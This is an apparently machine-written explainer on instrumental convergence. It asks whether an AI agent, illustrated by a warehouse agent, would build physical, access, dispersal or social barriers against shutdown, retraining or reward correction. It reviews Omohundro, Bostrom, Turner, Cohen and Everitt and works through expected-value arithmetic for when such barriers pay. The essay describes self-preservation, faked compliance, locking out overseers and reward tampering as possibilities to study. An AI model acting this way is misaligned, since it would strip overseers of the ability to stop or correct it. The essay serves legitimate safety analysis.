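# Would an AI agent build defences against being stopped? Barriers as instrumental goals, and how to prevent them

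## What would it mean for an AI agent to build defences against people?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps to achieve a goal. A program that runs a company's purchasing for a month, placing orders and reacting to what arrives, is plainly an agent, while a chatbot that answers a single question barely counts as one. AI safety researchers have worried for almost two decades that an agent may do better at its task if people cannot easily stop it, and may therefore arrange its surroundings to make stopping it hard. A barrier is any arrangement that makes it harder for the people in charge of an agent to stop, change or reclaim it.

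Suppose an agent manages a warehouse. It orders stock, plans shifts, sends out lorries and runs the building's doors, cameras and robots. A database records every delivery that a customer signs for, and the owner judges the agent by the monthly total. The agent's overseers are the people entitled to stop, correct or retrain it, here the owner, the site manager and the engineers who maintain the system. A burglar, a rival firm or a hacker with a stolen password is not an overseer.

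The agent's objective is whatever its choices aim at, whether or not its makers intended it. In a warehouse, for example, the owner wants parcels to reach customers, but training may have produced an agent that aims at a high delivery total in the database. This could go unnoticed for months, because the ordinary way to raise the total is to deliver parcels. The two objectives lead to different behaviour only in unusual situations, such as when a software fault lets the agent log a delivery that no lorry made.

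An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, not for its own sake. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, gives the example of a runner who buys new trainers to help her complete a marathon. Similarly, the warehouse agent keeps its lorries fuelled because it needs them for deliveries, even though nobody programmed it to value fuel. Staying switched on may be another instrumental goal, since the agent can't send out lorries when it is off. It wouldn't need to be conscious or fear death to have this goal. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that resistance to shutdown can follow from building systems that reliably pursue goals, because they need to survive to reach nearly all of them. How far this reasoning holds depends on assumptions about the agent, but it explains why someone might expect an agent to build barriers against being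 stopped.

### Four kinds of barrier

Physical barriers stand between people and machinery. If the warehouse agent runs on servers in a back room, it might order a stronger door for that room, hire guards for the site, or install a generator and batteries so that cutting the mains supply wouldn't turn it off.

Access barriers control whose instructions a system accepts. The agent might change the administrator's password, reduce the site manager's permissions so that the account can read reports but not halt anything, or revoke the account altogether. The manager could still walk up to the server, but their stop commands would not work.

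Dispersal means that people can no longer stop the agent in a single place. A trained model consists of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run a copy. An agent with a copy on rented machines in another country would keep running after the warehouse servers were shut down. The copy need not be exact. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects a self-protective system to spread over different locations both copies of itself and "proxy agents", which are separate systems that promote the same ends. Spreading them out helps because damage usually happens in one place at a time.

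Social barriers leave people able to switch the agent off but give them reasons not to. The agent could sign delivery contracts with heavy penalties for interruption, win allies among the staff, or take on the supply of medicines to the local hospital, so that a week's shutdown would hurt patients. It could also use persuasion. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a scenario in which AI systems talk their overseers out of switching them off, which would make every other defence unnecessary. Social barriers are probably the hardest of the four to notice, because each contract looks like ordinary business and may well be nothing more.

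A single barrier rarely protects an agent from being stopped, because overseers need only one way through. Someone can still pull the plug after an agent changes a password, and an engineer with remote access can get around a locked server room. An agent would have to block several routes before it was secure. Entrenchment is the state in which barriers have made stopping an agent slow, difficult or impossible, and it comes in degrees. A site manager with a key might need ten minutes to stop an agent, while an owner who must first persuade a foreign hosting company to act might need months.

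### Operation, objective and reward

People can do quite different things to an agent, and a barrier that works against one of them may be useless against another.

In the first case, the owner loses patience and orders the warehouse agent shut down. The order threatens the agent's operation, meaning its ability to keep running and acting. The generator, the locked server room and the copy abroad all affect whether it can.

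Suppose instead that the owner wants to keep the agent running but have engineers retrain it to aim for fewer parcels per shift and fewer injured workers. To keep its old objective, the agent could take control of who may alter the model weights, hide a backup of the earlier version, or feign compliance convincingly enough that the engineers call off the retraining. The generator and the guards would not help, because nobody intends to cut the power. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to win games of chess. It would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, because the change would mean less chess.

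Keeping the agent running and keeping its objective can conflict. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that for software able to copy itself, preserving its goals is in a sense more fundamental than preserving any particular body or program. On that view, the warehouse agent has no reason to resist if the owner replaces it overnight with a better system that also aims at deliveries, and it might even help with the handover. An agent might also give up part of its objective to keep running. Omohundro suggests that a system facing destruction would accept a modification that kept some of its original goals. A warehouse agent that could choose only between safety retraining and being scrapped would serve its current goals better by accepting the retraining.

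Protecting the source of the agent's reward is a separate kind of defence. In machine learning, a reward is the score that a training process uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. In the warehouse, the reward is the delivery total. Suppose an auditor suspects that the total is inflated and sets out to correct it, without shutting the agent down or rewriting its objective. A barrier against the auditor would have to protect the record. For example, the agent could hold sole permission to edit the database, or the loading-bay scanners could be set up so that only the agent can recalibrate them.

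Whether the agent has any reason to build that barrier depends on its objective. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) returns to the chess robot and supposes that it keeps an internal register of games won. If the robot aims to maximise the register, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly. If it aims to win games, a false number is worthless to it. By the same logic, a warehouse agent that aims to get parcels to customers wants an accurate record and should welcome an honest auditor, while one that aims to increase the recorded total has reason to shut the auditor out. Reward tampering is the term researchers use when an agent takes control of the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to measure. How far an agent would go to protect a reward it had seized is a separate question that needs its own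 argument.

Omohundro says that choosing between the two chess robots is a matter of stating the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world. This is harder than he suggests when engineers train a system on measured scores, because they cannot write the intended outcome into it and may not learn until much later which of the two objectives they produced.

### Who holds the key?

Still, a barrier is not in itself a sign of misbehaviour. Warehouses have locks to keep out thieves. Omohundro writes that a self-protective system would harden its hardware, store data redundantly and with error detection, spread it across sites, defend against intrusion and watch for deception. Competent IT departments already do most of these things, and an owner could fairly complain if the warehouse agent neglected them. Leaving them out would not make overseers safer, because a thief who copied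 the model weights could run the agent with no legitimate overseer.

So whether a lock is a barrier depends on whether it also works against the overseers, and on who holds the key. Suppose that after two break-ins the owner tells the agent to improve security, and the agent fits electronic locks to the server room. If the owner and the site manager have keys that open the door whatever the agent does, the locks don't restrict them. If the agent issues the keys, they can enter only as long as the agent allows it, so the lock is a barrier, even though the owner asked for it and the door has opened every time so far.

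There is also a case in between, likely to be common, in which the overseer has a key that works only as long as the agent allows it, which makes it worthless for oversight. The site manager carries a key card, for example, but the card reader checks each card against an access system that the agent runs, so the agent controls whether the manager can get in. The same problem arises with a stop button that sends a request to the agent's own software, or an administrator's account that the agent has permission to suspend.

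A barrier also doesn't require a motive. An automatic security rule might lock out the site manager for logging in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar computer, during an emergency when the manager needs to halt the agent. The manager is locked out whether or not anyone planned it, which is a good reason to define barriers by their effect. Motive still matters a great deal for what to do next. Engineers can fix a clumsy rule by rewriting it. But an agent that locked the manager out to avoid a shutdown has shown shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays its being switched off, and it may well find another way to resist after engineers block the first.

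Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by its overseers. Having barriers does not determine whether an agent is corrigible. A corrigible agent might run on a heavily defended system, so long as its overseers control access to it, while an agent with no barriers might still not be corrigible and just lack the means to build any.

### Where the idea comes from

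The argument predates the AI systems people now apply it to. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argues that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. The usual illustration is a chess robot whose owner assumes that anyone could unplug it if it misbehaved, but finds that it tries to prevent them.

In the paper, Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have a series of "drives". Such systems would model their own workings and improve themselves. They would clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is, and would come to act roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. They would guard their objective, reward and operation by protecting the utility function from modification, whatever measures their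 success from corruption, and themselves from harm. They would also acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In the paper, "drive" means only a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro later proposed counteracting such drives with cooperative goals inside the systems and a legal and enforcement structure around them. In the lecture, he was much less hopeful about confinement, saying that walls people put around a capable system to keep it from modifying itself would become "problems to solve".

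Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, reworked the idea four years later and gave it the name that stuck, instrumental convergence. The thesis says that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unaltered
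- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- the acquisition of resources

Omohundro lists guarding the measure of success separately, but Bostrom does not. Bostrom mentions literal barriers when discussing resources, where he says an agent could spend surplus material on "backup systems or perimeter defenses".

Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, like hunger. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of almost anything else they want, yet nobody has a drive to do it. If the warehouse agent ever bars the server room, it may likewise do so as a means to its other goals, without feeling any urge to.

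Omohundro makes a broader claim than Bostrom. In the lecture, Omohundro speaks of "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", while Bostrom refers only to many agents in many situations and attaches more conditions. For example, an agent may not seek extra resources if they are too hard to get. Both allow that an agent might sometimes change its own goals on purpose, either to make a promise or a threat believable, or because storing part of a goal uses more resources than keeping it is ever likely to be worth. Both reason about idealised agents that pick whichever action best serves a fixed goal, rather than from experiments, so their arguments leave open how closely any real system resembles such an agent.

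Bostrom cautions that knowing an agent has a convergent reason to do something does not tell us how it will do it, and a very capable agent may find ways that would not occur to its overseers. The warehouse owner could be quite sure that the agent gains from staying switched on, and still not know whether to look for a barrier at the server-room door, in the list of administrator accounts or in the contract with the hospital.

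## Why would an agent with a harmless objective want to be hard to stop?

Suppose the warehouse owner gives the agent one job for the month, delivering 1,000 crates to a customer. Finishing is worth 1 to the agent and failing is worth 0. Somebody has a 20% chance of stopping the agent before it finishes, perhaps for maintenance or because the owner changes plans, and nobody else would then complete the job. The agent's expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability, is 0.80.

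Now suppose the agent can build a barrier that cuts the chance of interruption to 2%, for example by removing the site manager's permission to halt it. Building the barrier takes time and money worth 0.05. The expected value with the barrier is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher expected value will build it. The calculation doesn't depend on the task, and would be the same for an agent that books dentist appointments. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) makes the same point without the numbers, and adds that this doesn't mean every AI system will protect itself.

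But suppose there is a 0.3 chance that overseers discover the barrier and switch the agent off. The agent now finishes only if nobody discovers the barrier and nothing else interrupts the work, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686. Subtracting 0.05 for building the barrier leaves an expected value of 0.636, well below the 0.80 the agent would get without it. With these numbers, the agent should leave the manager's permissions alone whenever the chance of discovery is above about 13%.

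To state the condition generally, let V be the value to the agent of finishing and S the value to it of being stopped. Let p be the chance of interruption without the barrier, q the chance with it, d the chance that overseers discover the barrier and switch the agent off, and c the barrier's cost. Building pays when

[(1 − d)(1 − q) − (1 − p)] × (V − S) > c

The term in square brackets is how much the barrier raises the chance of finishing, and V − S is what the agent loses by being stopped. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like this need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The formula assumes a simple one, in which an action promotes an objective by making success more likely.

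Higher stakes therefore don't make a conspicuous barrier worthwhile. Once the chance of discovery passes about 18%, the barrier in the example lowers the agent's chance of finishing the job, so the more valuable the job is, the more the agent loses on average by building the barrier.

The threat of discovery therefore deters only an agent that has something to lose. Suppose the agent reads an email saying there is a 90% chance of a shutdown this month. Doing nothing is now worth 0.10, while building the barrier is still worth 0.636 with a 30% risk of discovery. At that risk, building pays whenever the chance of interruption is above about 36%. Overseers who rely on catching misbehaviour should therefore expect the least protection just after they announce a shutdown.

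### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

I chose those numbers to make a point, and a sceptic could choose others.

Researchers have therefore tried to prove results for whole classes of agents. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to formalize the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom mathematically. They compare the kind of prediction they want to make to predicting that a much stronger chess program will beat you, which you can do without knowing its next move.

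The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions are available there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and follows a plan with the highest possible total.

The theorems concern a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. For the warehouse agent, this might be the staff car park. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that yields new resources from such a region without permanently using up any. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later replace it.

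They prove three things about cheap lunches:

- If a cheap lunch needs only resources that one of the agent's best plans leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. The agent loses nothing by doing so, but it may have equally good plans that leave the region alone.
- If the new resources let the agent score higher elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
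- The same holds when the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

So if panels over the car park would power more deliveries, the agent covers the car park, unless it values the parking spaces more than the extra deliveries.

A toy example in the paper shows how thorough such an agent would be. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can permanently destroy a bit by burning it for a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a bit. If there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it burns nearly every bit or turns it into a 1. Both kinds of region lose their original pattern, even if someone else valued it.

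These theorems cover every agent that meets their conditions, but the conditions are demanding. The agent has to find the best possible plan and know exactly what each plan would lead to. Each action has only one possible result, so the model can't represent a 30% chance of discovery. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that self-preservation therefore fits in only crudely. They suggest one could stipulate that the agent permanently loses all its useful actions if certain regions, which might include the server room, enter certain states. An agent with work left to do would then keep those regions out of those states. The model is therefore relevant to barriers only if the modeller adds the possibility of shutdown as an assumption.

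In the model, the agent also trades and cooperates with others as long as this gets it more than taking what it wants would. For example, a warehouse agent has a reason to keep its overseers happy only as long as it needs them for repairs and new contracts.

### What "tend to" means in the power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals directly with shutdown. It uses a standard model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

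Imagine that the warehouse agent has learned of a planned shutdown and can choose between two branches:

- It lets the shutdown go ahead, and stays off for good.
- It prevents the shutdown, and can then settle permanently into one of three activities:
  - moving parcels
  - moving furniture
  - moving medicines

Suppose an agent can end up either off or doing one of three activities, and only the long run counts. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 different orders. In six of them, being off has the highest reward, so the agent allows the shutdown. In the other 18, one of the activities has the highest reward, so the agent prevents it. With 99 possible activities instead of three, the agent would prevent the shutdown in 99% of the orders.

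"Tend to" refers to a count of this kind. Shuffling any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way gives a family of reward functions. An action tends to be optimal over an alternative if, in every such family, at least as many members favour the action as favour the alternative. The proof pairs each order in which being off comes top with the order made by swapping the rewards for being off and moving parcels, which favours staying on. This pairs all six orders that favour shutdown and leaves 12 unpaired orders that favour staying on.

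Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other states. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

Power here means how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two final states gets 2/3 on average, and one that can choose among three gets 3/4. Preventing shutdown therefore counts as seeking power, though in a much weaker sense than usual.

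The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next state may have no tendency to avoid shutdown, since being off for one step is as likely to have a high reward as any other state. Optimal agents also don't always take the option that gives them more power. In one example from the paper, a roundabout route leads to three final states and a direct route leads to two of them. The roundabout route gives more power, but the direct one is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Building a barrier can also be a detour, and an agent that can already get what it wants may have no use for one.

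Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, while real agents see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over.

### Do most objectives matter if nobody picks them at random?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that such reasoning supports predictions of catastrophe. His paper *Instrumental Divergence* begins by distinguishing what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. The terms c and d in the formula account for the same considerations in the case of barriers.

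Gallow then supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires and treat them as a random draw. Given any two one-off acts, such as locking the server room and leaving it open, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

This is consistent with the 18 out of 24 in the warehouse example, because preventing the shutdown there leads to a further choice. Gallow also considers such cases, including one where an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. The agent will probably wait, because it takes today's prize only if it prefers that prize to every later one. With four prizes, the chance of waiting on the first day is 3/4, the same proportion as in the warehouse example.

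Gallow disputes what this shows, because a tendency towards having more choices later is not the same as a tendency to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires will usually prefer to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Similarly, a warehouse agent might face more choices under overseers who keep giving it new work than alone in a locked building.

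Gallow finds that agents tend to preserve their desires in many simple decisions, and accepts that an agent might therefore resist a shutdown meant to change them. That would give the agent a reason to build barriers against retraining. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

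The best reply to Gallow is the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney observes that an agent that survives can still do nothing, which leads to roughly the same result as being destroyed. Survival therefore offers everything that destruction offers, and usually more, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival, and may give something up or take a risk to get it. This argument treats being idle and being off as the same result, which seems fair for an agent whose objective concerns crates, though some agents might care about the difference.

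Tarsney also shows that this may predict little. Suppose the year has four possible results, including a fire and a record number of deliveries. One arrangement lets the agent rule out any one result and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one result to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that can accept anything except a fire prefers the first arrangement because it can rule out the fire, while an agent that cares only about breaking the delivery record prefers the second because it raises the chance of a record from 1/3 to 1/2. Without knowing something about an agent's objective, nobody can say which arrangement it is more likely to choose.

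Many real barriers involve this kind of trade-off. An agent that locks out the site manager protects itself from one kind of shutdown but loses the manager's help. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and may predict little about agents in a world where nobody can get close to that. A warehouse agent that depends on an electricity company and answers to the courts is far from having absolute power.

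A more basic objection is that engineers choose what to train an agent for, rather than drawing its objective at random, and they can train it to accept being stopped. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. If training reliably produced agents that stop when told to, it wouldn't matter that most other possible agents would resist.

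One reply is that the incentive doesn't depend on a random draw. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but concedes that this establishes an incentive, not a prediction. It leaves open whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage. The formula requires only that V be larger than S for the agent in question. An agent trained to deliver crates probably meets this condition, because it can't move crates while it is off.

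The way engineers choose objectives could make agents more likely to avoid shutdown. Customers would reject the six orders that favoured shutdown, because they don't want a warehouse agent that prefers being off to every other outcome. But developers also train agents to follow instructions, which should make stopping on request more attractive to them. We can't determine from the theorems which of these influences is stronger.

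Researchers have since tried to bring the mathematics closer to trained systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* also describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent that learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result answers part of the objection because it concerns only goals that training could have produced. But Turner later argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. If so, counting reward functions may reveal little about trained agents' goals.

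Trained agents may also have more than one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks language models may be similar. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

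That is some evidence that the model understood what people want, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act during a month of work. Thorstad also argues mainly against a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power until humanity permanently lost control. Even if that claim is false, an agent could still lock a server room to keep people from stopping it.

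*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the picture of an agent with one rigid goal that determines all its decisions, because a language model picks its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of the conversation. This is a good objection to treating such a model as a perfect maximiser, but the incentive to be hard to stop requires only that an agent's choices respond to whether the task gets done. Other values, such as honesty or respect for instructions, give the agent reasons not to build a barrier, and for a scrupulous agent those reasons might outweigh the incentive in almost any situation. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) seems right to say that the critics "change the empirical burden" without removing the safety concern. Anyone who predicts that a particular system will resist shutdown needs evidence about that system.

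### What makes a barrier not worth building

Small changes to the crate example are enough to remove the incentive. Each row of the table changes only one thing.

| Change to the example | Value without barrier | Value with barrier | Does building pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.93 | Yes |
| The job takes a day instead of a month | 0.99 | 0.95 | No |
| The agent has already secured 95% of the value | 0.99 | 0.95 | No |
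| There is a 30% chance that overseers discover the barrier and switch the agent off | 0.80 | 0.64 | No |
| The barrier costs 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | No |
| Somebody else would probably finish the job (90% chance) | 0.98 | 0.95 | No |
| The agent values being stopped as much as finishing | 1.00 | 0.95 | No |

A short horizon gives the agent less reason to build a barrier because there is less time for anyone to interrupt it. A 20% risk over a month is about 0.7% for a single day, so a barrier that reduces the payoff by 0.05 isn't worth building. But if the job took a year of uninterrupted work at the same monthly risk, the agent would have a 7% chance of finishing without the barrier, and an expected value of 0.73 with it.

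A bounded task is one that the agent can complete, after which further effort gains nothing. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to gather resources would just delay it. But a bounded task alone doesn't remove the incentive to build a barrier. The crate job was bounded, and the barrier was still worth building because there was a real chance that the agent would be interrupted before it finished. The incentive shrinks as the agent completes more of the work, provided that it gets credit for what it has already done.

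How hard a barrier is to build and how likely it is to be discovered depend partly on the agent's abilities. A locked steel door is expensive and easy to see, while a change to a permissions file may take seconds and go unnoticed for months. A more capable agent may also be better at hiding what it does. Overseers who rely on barriers being hard to build and easy to discover would have to keep improving their monitoring as agents improve.

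The agent's incentive to resist being stopped also depends on whether it aims to deliver the crates itself or only to have them delivered. If a competent team would take over after a shutdown, an agent with the second aim loses little by being stopped. An owner could weaken the incentive by keeping a backup team ready and making sure the agent knows about it.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no incentive to build a barrier, because it values finishing (V) and being stopped (S) equally, so V − S is zero. This balance is hard to get right. If the agent values being stopped slightly less than finishing, it can still gain from a barrier that takes few enough resources to build. If it values being stopped more, it gains by provoking its overseers into switching it off.

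## Why might guarding a reward lead to ever stronger defences?

An agent that aims to keep a reward coming never gets closer to finishing, because somebody could cut the reward off on any future day. Its need for a barrier therefore doesn't shrink over time, as it does for an agent with crates to deliver. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable enough agent of this kind would seize the source of its reward and defend it with everything it could get.

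The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Nobody can write complete rules for a warehouse, as programmers can for the small world of chess, so an agent working there has to find out what its rewards depend on.

### The box and the camera

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. Engineers point a camera at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera records. Real measures of success have flaws, which people often blame when an AI system learns the wrong thing. The magic box has no such flaws, but its number still has to reach the agent through a physical device.

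After a year of work, the agent could explain its rewards in two ways. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera reads. Both fit the agent's whole history, because the camera has only ever read the number on the box.

The agent can test the box and camera hypotheses by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the number on the paper is 1, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so the box hypothesis is wrong.

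No experiment could rule out the camera hypothesis, since every reward arrives through the camera. If the agent leaves the camera alone, both hypotheses still fit the evidence, and if it interferes, only the camera hypothesis does. The same problem can arise without a box. People might give an agent a large reward to show that they are happy with the state of the world, and the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues point out that "no observation can refute" this conclusion.

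In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewer suggests that engineers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the engineers would need some signal for "this doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated, and with enough complications the agent might dismiss it. Cohen would like other researchers to find out whether this approach could work.

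An agent that cared about the world would not want a false reward of 1, just as the chess robot wants real wins. The argument applies to an agent that treats reward as evidence of what to aim at, and so changes its aim when it learns where the reward comes from.

### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from the box to a disaster. Cohen explains them to Hear This Idea roughly as follows:

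1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds working out what scores points.
2. It plans rationally when it is unsure, and runs a test if the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming preference for the box hypothesis. A program that only plays chess might well have one, because "winning at chess brings reward" is far simpler than a story about a planet, a computer and a simulated chessboard.
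4. Testing is cheap.
5. An agent with enough ways of acting could gain lasting control of its reward.
6. A much more capable agent will beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. The opponents here are the people who want to turn it off.

How much reward the agent would give up to run the test depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.6 a day for doing its job, and testing the camera would mean losing one day's reward. It gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance of being true. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can hold up a 1 from then on and gain an extra 0.4 a day, so the expected gain from testing is 0.004 for each remaining day. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 150 further days, but not if it cares only about this week.

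By lasting control, Cohen means something close to taking over the world. If the agent only taped a number to its camera, people would take the number down and switch the agent off, so it would have to control everyone who might do that. The interviewer objects that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and expects an agent that can't do it to avoid doing anything that looks bad.

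The argument is difficult to check because an agent that wants to seize its reward but can't yet get away with it will leave the camera alone, just as an agent with no interest in the camera would.

### From a piece of paper to a fortress

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when a camera detects a person smiling. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. The article compares this to heroin addiction, except that the agent can still think clearly and plan, and it now plans to stop anyone from ever removing the photograph.

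Tampering therefore strengthens the agent's general incentive to avoid interruption. Before the agent interfered with the camera, its overseers were getting useful work from it and had little reason to turn it off. Once they find the photograph, they have a very good reason to do so, and an agent that intends to tamper must therefore also plan to keep them away.

Cohen argues that the threat would remain the same if the agent edited its own memory so that the reward always read 1. The engineers could still shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would have to secure the computer instead of the camera.

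Using other AI agents as guards may not help either. If the guards also aim at reward, a more capable agent could offer them the maximum reward for ever if they don't interfere, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Guards that didn't aim at reward would be harder to bribe.

Even if no person interfered with the camera, a comet or cosmic ray could still damage it. Cohen told the University of Oxford that the agent can always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors", and always will. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would end up competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

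### What is a little more security worth?

Suppose the agent has secured a reward of 1 a year. It values each year's reward at 99% of the previous year's, which gives it a discount factor of 0.99. There is also a risk p each year that it loses the reward for good. This year's reward is certain, next year's is worth 0.99(1 − p), the year after's is worth the square of that, and so on. The total is

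1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − p))

| Yearly risk of losing the reward | Value to the agent | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | |
| 0.5% | 67 | 17 |
| 0.25% | 80 | 13 |
| 0.125% | 89 | 9 |
| 0 | 100 | |

Each halving of the risk brings a smaller gain than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so Cohen is right that the agent always benefits from stronger defences. Whether it builds them depends on what else it could do with the materials.

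If each halving of the yearly risk used up resources that could otherwise have brought the agent a reward of 2, it would stop after the fifth, at about 0.03%, because the sixth would gain it only 1.5. But an agent that already receives the highest possible reward can't use resources to get a higher one. It has no better use for steel, electricity or guards than security, so it has no reason to stop. A warehouse agent that aims at real deliveries has a better use for such resources, because it needs lorries.

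So the agent would keep strengthening its defences without limit only if it wanted nothing else. Even then, building could become too risky, because a new wall might fall on the camera or alert people who hadn't noticed the old one. Cohen accepts a version of this point, telling Hear This Idea that once the agent is almost certain of its reward for ever, it finds it less attractive to do things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart.

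The agent would also need very accurate forecasts. After ten halvings, another one adds about 0.05, or less than three weeks' reward over the agent's whole future. Cohen's idealised agent would act on that difference. A trained system whose estimates are wrong by a few per cent couldn't detect it, and might settle for simple defences, such as a good lock and a spare generator, which could still be enough to keep its overseers out.

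### Which part would the agent tamper with?

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of reward tampering: changing the program that calculates the reward, and feeding that program false information. Putting paper in front of a camera is the second kind. They don't count ordinary gaming as tampering. For example, a coding model that copies the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem has cheated, but it hasn't interfered with the process that scores it.

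The method is to draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. However capable an agent becomes, it can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even with such a chain, the agent may have no incentive to tamper. For example, an agent gains nothing by changing its reward program if the program already gives full marks for everything.

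One of their examples is a simple grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly pays for rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the program. There are also squares where the agent can change the payments itself. Everitt and colleagues work out what different designs would do:

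- A standard reinforcement learning agent makes the program pay for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- Another design judges future results by the reward program it has now, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. It leaves the payments alone but walks around the user.
- A third design also judges results by its present program, but plans as if the program will never change. It neither alters the payments nor avoids the user.

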